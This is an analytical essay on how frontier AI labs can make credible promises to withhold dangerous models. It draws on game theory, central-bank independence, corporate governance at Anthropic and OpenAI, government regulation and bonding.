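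*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same three cases in a fuller model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. Once the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and this risk can grow as the gap widens. When the risk is low, racing is stable but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are stable, and at high levels only restraint is. Faster progress in safety research also favours restraint. The firms in this model care only about their profits, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

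Commentators disagree about which dilemma AI labs face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could be sure the other would too. In a trust dilemma, good evidence about each other's plans is enough for two labs to withhold their models. Labs in a prisoner's dilemma also need some penalty for releasing, because each would gain by releasing even if it were certain that the other would withhold. Which dilemma they face depends partly on how much damage they expect to suffer themselves, so an incident that frightens executives could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

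A lab that withholds a model and keeps its abilities secret gives competitors reason to worry about what it is doing with the model. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose internal capabilities stay hidden until they deploy, and find that a longer lag before deployment makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. A lab that wants its rivals to hold back may therefore need to tell them more about the model than it would like.

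### Clauses that release a lab when others move

A lab can write an exception for rivals into its promise. OpenAI did this in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, saying it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In a looser framework from February 2025, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic had a comparable clause before it dropped its promise to pause.

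The best argument for such clauses is honesty. If a lab would follow a rival anyway, a promise without the clause misleads anyone who plans around it. With the clause, a hospital knows to watch other labs' releases too.

A clause saying that a lab will match a rival's release can also deter the rival. Suppose that in the table each release does only $1 billion of damage to each lab, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. B then earns $11 billion by releasing alone and $10 billion if both withhold, so an unconditional promise by A gives B a reason to release. But if A has said it will match B, B's earnings fall to $9 billion as soon as A does so. If these are annual rates, B gains over the year only if it stays ahead for more than half of it. The threat works best if A can release quickly, as a lab with a finished model it has withheld can. It works badly against a developer with few customers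 to lose, such as a small company that publishes weights to attract attention.

If labs may relax their rules when a rival releases a model, each can use another's release as a reason to do so. Suppose a company publishes a model with weak safeguards. A second lab relaxes its rules in response, then a third cites the second, and nobody has broken a promise. The justification gets weaker at each step, because a model roughly comparable to the previous one may be much more dangerous than the first. OpenAI's conditions for relaxing its rules would slow this down, but OpenAI itself decides whether another lab's safeguards are "comparable" and whether its own adjustment adds much risk. A lab under commercial pressure is most likely to err in its own favour on judgments like these.

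The annex for Model X could deal with some of this in two sentences: "If the tester confirms that another developer's model on general release reaches the annex score with its safeguards on, we may release a guarded version of X 60 days after the tester publishes that finding. A release made under a clause like this one does not count." The tester leaves the rival's safeguards on because that is the version attackers can use. The 60 days give defenders some warning, though the lab loses customers while it waits. The second sentence makes every lab compare itself with the original release, so one release under such a clause can't be used to justify another. The clause covers only a model that is already out, since rumours of a rival's launch are common and a lab could nearly always find one to justify its own release.

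### "We will if the others do"

Under a conditional commitment, a lab's promise takes effect only when other labs make it too. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks labs' safety practices, recommends this for measures that would help if every frontier lab took them but would be burdensome and ineffective for one lab alone. It also recommends that the lab explain how it could get assurance that the others will act. Without that explanation, a lab can make the promise knowing that the others will never join and that it will never have to act.

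If two labs each promise to withhold a model when the other does, both can keep their word without ever withholding anything. Treaties usually solve this problem by coming into force once a stated number of countries have signed. Labs could similarly sign one text that takes effect for all of them on the day the last named lab signs.

The text also has to name the labs. "All frontier labs" includes companies that would never sign, and each extra member makes it harder to be sure of the whole group. In the table, A needed to be more than 50% sure that B would hold back. If A faces four independent rivals, and a release by any one of them does as much damage as B's, it needs to be about 84% sure of each. A smaller group is easier to trust, but its members have to accept that outsiders may release. According to Axios, American labs and officials worry that China would take the lead if the US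 slowed down alone, since Chinese open-weight models are catching up. A group of American labs might agree to hold back for as long as they keep a specified lead over everyone else.

Each lab then has to be able to check what the others are doing. Better checking usually helps, but it can do harm at first. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a model of two firms racing towards a disaster that they can avoid by stopping. With low trust, they always race until the disaster happens. With intermediate trust, they may do the same, or both may stop at once. In that case, faster detection means each firm loses less by waiting to see the other stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes stable again. A joint promise with a fixed starting date would reduce this problem, because no lab would have to go first.

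Competition law is another obstacle. Rivals that agree to keep products off the market may look like a cartel, even when their reason is safety. Such an agreement may therefore need government approval before anyone can rely on it.

### Warnings that rivals do not believe

A lab often withholds a model because it has seen evidence of danger, and it wants its rivals to act on that evidence too. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), explains why they may not. It models two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting risk. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

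The model's first main result is that labs can fall into a "hysteresis trap". Because they fear losing their place in the race, they require too high a level of risk before they will act, and even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action. The second result is that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence altogether by disclosing only the evidence that makes a warning look more severe, since a rival has reason to suspect that the warning is meant to slow it down. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself.

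This is a problem for a lab with a large lead, because its rivals have no model capable enough to reproduce its findings. An outside tester that the lab and its rivals trust could help, or the lab could give its rivals' safety staff limited access to the withheld model.

A warning that rivals do believe can also lead them to speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a lab whose verified warning helps defenders but also reveals something about how far its research has advanced. If evidence of the hazard is a strong enough sign of a competitive threat, the rival sometimes makes its next investment sooner. Paying labs to report more hazards produces more warnings, but makes each one more likely to speed up the rival. Adding a confidential channel can reduce this effect. A lab withholding a model therefore has a reason to make its promise in public but share the technical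 details privately with defenders and testers. Competitors can still infer from the promise that the lab has something worth withholding.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026 employees of the frontier labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. They acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". On 28 July, when akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) copied the public list of signatories, it had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials.

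The statement binds nobody, but it may have made joint restraint a little more likely by showing executives at each lab that senior people at the others also wanted it. In the payoff table, each lab's best choice depends on what it believes the others want. However, the signatories asked someone else to make them slow down, and most of them do not decide when their employers release models.

In September, Amodei (2026) made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. Under his plan, companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally their governments would seek agreement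 with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

The government responded on 29 September, when President Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to voluntary standards with independent audits. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the pact creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

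The Accord also does little about the race between labs. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that each gain from arriving earlier but bear only part of the danger their speed adds. In an illustrative calculation, three racing labs get through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months, whereas a common rule on the share of resources they put into research would stretch it to 69 months. The Accord audits safety but doesn't limit speed, so in this model each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. The figures depend on the calibration, but the reasoning also applies to release promises. An audit can confirm that a lab has kept its promise, but it doesn't reduce what the lab loses by keeping it.

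*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier. Amodei described Anthropic's own actions as first steps towards following this framework voluntarily, which the company hoped to formalise over time. By the standard used here, that hope is a plan. The principles would bind labs only if Congress passed them.

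Amodei also defends a "race to the top", in which one lab adopts good practices and others copy them to compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead on safety, and so encourages others to join both races. A race to the top may work for practices that cost little, but withholding a valuable model is hard to spread by example, because a lab that copies it gives up sales that its rivals may win.

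### A shared limit measured by perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed on 22 November that labs measure their progress on a common scale. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. The log-perplexity is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities, with the sign reversed. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69, using natural logarithms, and a perplexity of 2. Lower scores mean better predictions.

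OpenAI published scores for its own models, including one it had not released. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that OpenAI measured the models on code set aside from training. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, the scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that they will not cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) adds that he thinks AI could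 help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

Like a good reversal condition, this sets a measurable limit and states what event would lift it. But it would apply to development, so it would restrict labs' internal use of powerful models as well as their releases. Perplexity also has several weaknesses as the measure.

Scores from different labs are hard to compare because labs split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, so the negative logarithms add up to 800 for each. A model that splits the file into 1,000 tokens scores 0.80, while one that splits it into 1,250 scores 0.64 and appears to have crossed a limit of 0.68. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic sooner. OpenAI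 staff replied that adjusting for this was not hard. In this example, dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same score.

Perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict text, and this problem is harder to fix. Later training can make a model much more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same although they came out almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight models and estimated that, at a fixed perplexity, their scores on a broad index of capabilities rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year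 overall. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress.

A lab could also make its model look worse than it is. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but may be as capable as any other. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most plausible measures. An outside tester could make cheating harder by choosing the texts and keeping them secret, but it would need access to each lab's base models, the versions before later training.

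Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date, and OpenAI staff said afterwards that they were not making a specific proposal, so it does not yet bind anyone, including OpenAI. The company did give something up by publishing its scores, which Pachocki admitted gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Information like the score for the unreleased model makes joint restraint easier to sustain. OpenAI could turn the proposal into a conditional commitment by choosing a number and a milestone, and naming the labs that must sign before the limit takes effect.

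## Choosing who decides on release

When a rival launches a similar model, the executives who promised to hold theirs back have the most to gain by breaking the promise. A lab can make the promise more likely to hold by giving the decision to people who would be less tempted to break it. Governments do the same when they let an independent central bank set interest rates. Economists call this delegation, and they disagree about how much it achieves.

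### How delegation is supposed to work

Kenneth Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed that governments appoint a "conservative" central banker, someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. People who know the banker's views expect low inflation and set their wages and prices accordingly. But the government should not choose the most extreme candidate, because a banker who cared only about inflation would do nothing to soften a recession.

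The earlier model of a lab with private information gives a similar result. Suppose the lab hands the decision to a delegate who also knows s, the best level of access given the lab's private evidence, but who counts an extra harm of (k/2)π² from any access at all. The delegate chooses

π = (as + b)/(a + k)

With a = 1, b = 4 and the same range for s as before, a delegate with k = 0.7 reduces the average loss to about 0.75, compared with 3.7 under the best cap, because the delegate's choice still rises and falls with s. But with k = 10 the loss is about 12, worse than the 8 under full discretion, so a safety officer who would never release anything is a poor delegate.

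Carl Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, suggested changing the banker's pay instead of looking for a banker with unusual views. If the banker loses a fixed sum for each point of inflation, the penalty can cancel the temptation to inflate and still leave the banker free to respond to a crisis. In the lab model, a delegate who loses b for each step of access chooses exactly s. A delegate who never shared in the gain from release makes the same choice, which is the argument for giving the decision to people with no stake in the company. Lab executives usually hold shares, so their pay gives them an incentive to release.

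New Zealand came closest to Walsh's idea. A 1989 law let the government dismiss the governor of its central bank for missing an agreed inflation target. Inflation rose above the target range in the mid-1990s, but the governor kept his job.

A delegate with complete control may do great damage in an unforeseen situation. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann therefore lets the government overrule the central banker, but with a penalty for doing so. The banker acts independently in normal times and makes some concessions in an extreme crisis to avoid being overruled, so the government never needs to use the power. Canada's finance minister has been able to issue a written directive to the central bank since 1967, but must publish it. No minister issued one in the following half-century.

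A lab has reason to overrule the delegate when it would gain more from an early release than overruling would cost it. In the earlier examples, the gain from an early release was $3 billion in calm conditions and $9 billion once everyone expected the lab to break its promise. If overruling the delegate would cost the lab $5 billion in lost trust, departing staff and lawsuits, the delegate's decision would stand in the first case but not in the second.

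Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that delegation only moves the problem to whoever enforces the arrangement. The government has to enforce Walsh's contract, but it still wants the burst of inflation and has little reason to punish a central banker for providing it. Likewise, a safety committee gives outsiders little assurance if the chief executive can dissolve it at will.

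McCallum is right that delegation alone can't create commitment, but delegating the release decision still helps if taking it back is slow, public and expensive. To judge a delegate, an outsider needs to know who appoints and removes them, what they are paid, what they know about the model, and who can override them.

### Does independence lower inflation?

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and averaged about 3% inflation. New Zealand and Spain had two of the least independent and averaged 7.6% and 8.5%. Countries with independent banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment, so independence did not seem to harm the economy.

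In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti studied up to 72 countries. They found that legal independence was associated with low inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where how often the governor changed was a much better predictor of inflation. The law might set a governor's term at eight years, but in practice each new finance minister brought in a new governor.

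Studies that use newer indices offer more support for legal independence. In *More Effective than We Thought*, Garriga and Rodriguez (2020) looked at 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013 and found lower inflation where the law gave the central bank more independence, especially in democracies. In *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, Klomp and de Haan (2010) pooled 59 studies and found signs that journals had favoured positive results, but an effect on inflation remained after they corrected for this.

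Whether independence causes low inflation is less certain. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that in some countries a powerful financial sector opposes inflation, and its lobbying produces both an independent central bank and stable prices. Campillo and Miron (1997) found in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* that independence explained little once they allowed for other differences, such as openness to trade and past inflation. The best evidence for a causal effect comes from sudden reforms. When Britain's new government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997, investors' long-term inflation expectations fell promptly.

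The same doubt applies to AI labs, since a lab that sets up a strong independent body may be one that would have been careful anyway. Whether the body causes the caution doesn't matter to a hospital that only wants to predict the lab's behaviour, but it matters to a legislator who wants to impose such a body on a careless lab, because it may do little good there.

### The Federal Reserve under pressure

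A central bank's independence can weaken in practice without any change in the law, as it did in the United States when President Nixon pressed the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, for easier money before the 1972 election. Thomas Drechsel used records of presidents' meetings with Fed officials to estimate the effect of such pressure, and found that it raised prices persistently but did not raise output.

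The Fed's governors serve terms of up to fourteen years, and the president can remove them only "for cause", which the law does not define. In August 2025 President Trump, who wanted much lower interest rates, announced that he was dismissing Governor Lisa Cook, alleging that she had made false statements in mortgage applications before she joined the Fed. She denied wrongdoing and sued. Lower courts kept her in office, and she was still serving when the Supreme Court heard the case in January 2026.

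That month the chairman, Jerome Powell, disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas over his testimony about building renovations. He called the investigation a pretext for pressuring the Fed on interest rates. Three former chairs, including Ben Bernanke, condemned it. Trump then nominated Kevin Warsh to succeed Powell, and in October 2026 the White House wanted Warsh to cut rates.

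Trump needed no new law for any of these steps. The dispute over Cook is about whether a president who dislikes an official's decisions can remove her for a "cause" found elsewhere in her life. A lab's trustees could face the same tactic with much less protection, since they have no Senate committee or bond market to deter their removal. A removal clause should therefore list the permitted grounds and specify who decides whether they apply.

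### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's version of an independent board of governors is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees and owns one special share, called Class T. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October, this share generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board of directors (four of the seven).

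The seven co-founders control another single share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other three directors. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November, and the public investors share the remaining 49.9%. Selling more shares to the public cannot dilute the founders' majority (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). That majority ends when fewer than three founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days, whereas the Trust's share has no expiry date.

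Investors therefore can't force Anthropic to release a withheld model by voting out its directors. This removes one source of pressure, though the company still needs investors' money and its staff still hold shares. But keeping investors out of the decision doesn't give it to the trustees.

The trustees have no vote on a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies them authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had seen no explicit requirement to leave even the most dangerous release decisions to the board. To stop a release against the executives' wishes, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected, and the board would then have to order the chief executive to stop it. This could take too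 long, since a lab can put a model on sale in an afternoon.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. That seems accurate only in this indirect sense. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Anthropic must also warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. A warning gives the trustees time to act through the board. Publishing the weights might well count as a transfer, but selling access to the model might not.

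#### Appointment and pay

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Anthropic says existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company. In 2023, it said trustees served one-year terms. Such a short term threatens their independence less when fellow trustees control renewal than if the chief executive did. Even so, a Fed governor with ten years left is freer to anger people than a trustee who faces renewal within a year.

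The trustees hold no shares and are paid only for their time and service, so in Walsh's terms they have no gain from release to offset. But a trustee can later take a job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of the job influenced him as a trustee, but a future trustee who hopes for a similar offer would have a reason not to annoy the company. To address the same problem at the Fed, US law bars governors from working for a member bank for two years if they leave before their term ends.

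Turnover has been high. Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains. At least five people have left in about three years, or roughly one per seat. Economists would treat that rate as a warning sign in a central bank. Some left for harmless reasons, though. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a sceptical LessWrong post, reports that Jason Matheny left to avoid conflicts of interest with his work at RAND and Paul Christiano left to join a government safety institute.

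Bernanke joined the Trust in July 2026. He ran the Fed from 2006 to 2014, introduced the unemployment threshold described earlier, and has a reputation that does not depend on Anthropic. He has also experienced political pressure on an independent body. But Anthropic said he would contribute mainly to its economic research, and the other trustees' backgrounds are in global health, national security and physics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Rogoff's conservative banker had to dislike inflation more than the public did. The equivalent here is a trustee who worries more about a dangerous release than Anthropic's executives do, and outsiders cannot tell whether these trustees do.

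#### Information

The trustees advise the board and executives on critical decisions, and they reportedly had a part in the limited rollout of Mythos Preview. Advice can matter a great deal when executives respect the adviser. But outsiders can't learn much about the Trust's independence from that decision, because everyone may have agreed on it.

The model of the ideal delegate assumes that the delegate knows s as well as the lab does, but part-time trustees know mostly what the staff tell them. The Trust's power to ask for outside review of Anthropic's risk reports helps with this. Trustees also have some chance to speak in public, because Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the Trust. A trustee who thought a promise was in danger of being broken could say so there, though perhaps months too late.

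#### Who can overrule the Trust

The rules for overruling the trustees matter most for McCallum's objection, and they have been the hardest to establish. In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the Trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the Trust might have little real power if stockholders could rewrite it, and pointed out that Anthropic had not published how large the majority had to be.

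Some reports put the stockholder vote needed to override the Trust at 85%, but neither Anthropic's 2023 account nor its charter before the listing confirms that number. A user called "loops" read the charter in early October 2026, found no way for stockholders to override the Trust, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might limit whom the Trust can put on the board.

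If an 85% threshold applied to the general vote, the founders could block any attempt to dismantle the Trust, because everyone else together has only 49.9% of the votes. To dismantle it themselves, the founders would need about 70% of the other votes, which would be a fairly strong protection. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trustees. Employees have their own class of voting share, Class E, for certain limited matters. If he is right, the founders would not need support from Amazon, Google or the public, and the 85% threshold would be a poor measure of how secure the Trust is.

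The employees might refuse to consent to a release. Hundreds of them signed the July call to pace AI development, and staff who fear an early release would be unlikely to support founders who want one. But employees also own shares that a successful release would make more valuable. Requiring their consent is an obstacle to release only if their fears outweigh that interest, and nobody can be sure in advance that they will.

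For now the founders matter more than the trustees. They have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, which reduces their financial temptation to release a model but does not remove it. Lichtenberg reports that each founder holds about 240 million shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in October, each founder's stake would be worth about $21 billion, and the 20% they keep would be worth about $4 billion. A founder who cares about the causes that will receive the rest also has a reason to want the shares to rise in value.

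Unless a majority of the founders agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. A disagreement among them, perhaps over whether to release a dangerous model, could therefore let investors choose three of the directors. The trustees would still choose the other four, provided they fill the seats. In early October, one of the Trust's four seats had been empty since May, which left three directors on each side and gave the chief executive the casting vote.

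When the founders' control ends, under the plan in the prospectus, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third will face election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The Trust would then have by far the most power at Anthropic. But a promise to withhold a model for a year depends on the people in charge now.

### OpenAI's board and the Foundation

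In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had about as much formal independence as a company can give them. A non-profit board controlled the business, most of its members had no shares, and it could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Altman was back within days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Many of the employees were about to sell shares at a high valuation. Most of the directors who had removed Altman then left the board. The episode shows that employees and investors can take power away from the people who legally hold it. It does not show what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous release, because an independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust and not a worry about safety.

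McCallum had in mind a government that could repeal a statute. Nobody had to change a rule to make OpenAI's directors back down, because they could not run a company without staff. Anthropic's trustees would face the same problem if they used their power over the board to remove the company's leaders. Blocking one release would be a much smaller act. Fewer staff would revolt because most would keep their jobs and shares, so trustees would be more willing to use the power to block a release.

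OpenAI gives one body that narrower power. Since October 2025 the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has owned about 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. Stokel-Walker reports that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. By default, though, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough, after advice from an internal group, and that decision stands unless the committee intervenes.

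The critics doubt that it would. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the directors are hardly more constrained than they were in 2023, and says Altman chose the current board. Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, but says that with directors in both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The overlap has two partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined the Foundation in September 2026 and attends the company's board without a vote.

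Fried compares the arrangement with Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, an independent board kept responsibility for its social mission, and years later the two sides fought in court over what that responsibility meant. He argues that a structure has to work with successors who are less congenial than the people who designed it. A one-year promise is less exposed to this problem, but a lab may still change chief executives or owners in that time.

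| Test | Federal Reserve governors | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI's Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President nominates, Senate confirms | Existing trustees, after consulting the company | Altman chose the current board, according to Fried |
| Removal | Only "for cause", a phrase now in dispute | One-year terms in Anthropic's 2023 account | No outside shareholders to vote directors out |
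| Pay | Fixed salary | Paid for their time, with no shares | The Foundation itself owns about 26% of the company |
| Information | Large staff of their own | Company briefings, and outside review on request | Most directors also sit on the company's board |
| Power over the decision | Vote on interest rates | Elect and remove four of seven directors | The safety committee can halt a release |
| Override | Congress can change the law | Founders and employees together, as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus | In 2023, staff and investors, without any formal power |

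OpenAI's committee has the better power and Anthropic's trustees have the cleaner incentives. A lab that wanted both could write something like this into its promise on Model X:

"Until the end date, we will not release Model X without the Trust's written consent. Trustees will receive the tester's full results when our executives do. No trustee who serves during this period may work for us for two years afterwards. Any vote to overrule or replace the trustees will be public and take effect after 90 days."

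Since 2024, Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, has expressly allowed a company to agree with a stockholder not to take certain actions without that stockholder's approval. The Trust is a stockholder, so a clause like this could be binding. The executives could still withhold the model for longer, as they could under the cap, and the trustees would decide only whether an exception applies. The trustees could still misjudge the evidence, and a determined majority could still overrule them, but it would have to do so publicly and wait three months to gain anything.

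### The state as decider

A government can also make the decision instead of the lab. In June 2026, a US export-control order took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days, within weeks of their launch. While the order was in force, Anthropic could not choose to release the models, so outsiders did not have to rely on its restraint.

For the same reason, outsiders can't judge Anthropic's reliability from the 18 days the models were offline. An honest lab and an opportunistic one would both have obeyed the order. If Anthropic had kept the models offline that long because it had promised to, while customers complained and competitors gained, outsiders would have had reason to trust it more. But Anthropic had not promised to withhold these two models, so neither the suspension nor the return to service tested a promise.

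The order also cut off everyone's access to Mythos 5, including that of the vetted partners who used it to repair security flaws. A well-drafted promise would treat those partners separately from other users. A lab that has promised defenders a head start should warn them that a government may interrupt their access.

Defenders cannot plan around such an order as they can around a promise with a date, because the order can arrive without notice. Officials can also lift it for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as trade negotiations or pressure from a large employer. A government has its own time inconsistency, since it gains by announcing strict rules that reassure the public but may want to relax them once a foreign competitor catches up. McCallum's objection applies here because the temptation to relax the rules has moved from the lab to the White House.

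Congress could make the government's role more predictable. By early December 2026, its members had made three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on release by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

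If a release needs a regulator's approval, the model stays withheld when the regulator lacks staff or evidence, whereas a regulator that can only block releases must act in time to stop one. Requiring approval therefore gives the lab a reason to produce good evidence quickly, much as a reversal condition does. It also gives the lab a reason to lobby, and an understaffed regulator could hold up harmless models for months.

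If the law barred every American lab from releasing a certain kind of model without approval, a lab that waited would not lose customers to an American rival that released without waiting, which is a problem no trustee can solve. Foreign developers who publish their weights would remain outside the regulator's practical reach, so labs would still face some pressure to release.

A regulator inside the Commerce Department, however, does poorly on the tests applied to the trustees. The president appoints the commerce secretary and can dismiss the secretary without showing cause, the requirement that has so far protected Cook. A regulator with fixed terms, its own technical staff and a duty to publish its reasons would be harder to pressure. Whether Congress can still protect such officials from dismissal depends partly on how the courts rule on the president's power to remove them.

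A lab's own promise would still matter under such a law. Suppose a lab has promised its partners to withhold Model X for twelve months, and the regulator approves the model in month seven. The lab could then legally sell it and use the approval as an excuse. If the lab waits the remaining five months, outsiders see that it keeps its promise even when the law doesn't require it to, which they could not learn from watching it obey an order.

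## Posting a bond that is lost if the promise is broken

Executives who badly want to release a model may find a way to overrule trustees who refuse. A lab can make this less tempting by posting a bond, which means handing over money or another asset that it loses if it breaks its promise. Outsiders can see how much money the lab has put up, whereas they can only guess how much it values its reputation.

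### Bribes and hostages

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how a government can stop its officials from taking bribes. Suppose a bribe is worth $10,000 and the chance of getting caught is one in five. An official who would lose less than $50,000 if caught comes out ahead on average by taking the bribe. The government can create a large enough loss by paying officials more than they could earn elsewhere and dismissing those it catches. It can recover the extra pay by charging officials a fee when they take the job. The fee is in effect a bond, which honest officials earn back through their higher pay.

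In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) applied a similar idea to companies that depend on each other. A supplier that builds a factory to serve one customer is vulnerable to that customer once the factory is finished. The supplier is safer if the customer also puts something at risk, as medieval rulers did when they exchanged hostages. The best hostage is valuable to the giver but not to the holder, because the holder then has no reason to keep it once the giver has done as promised.

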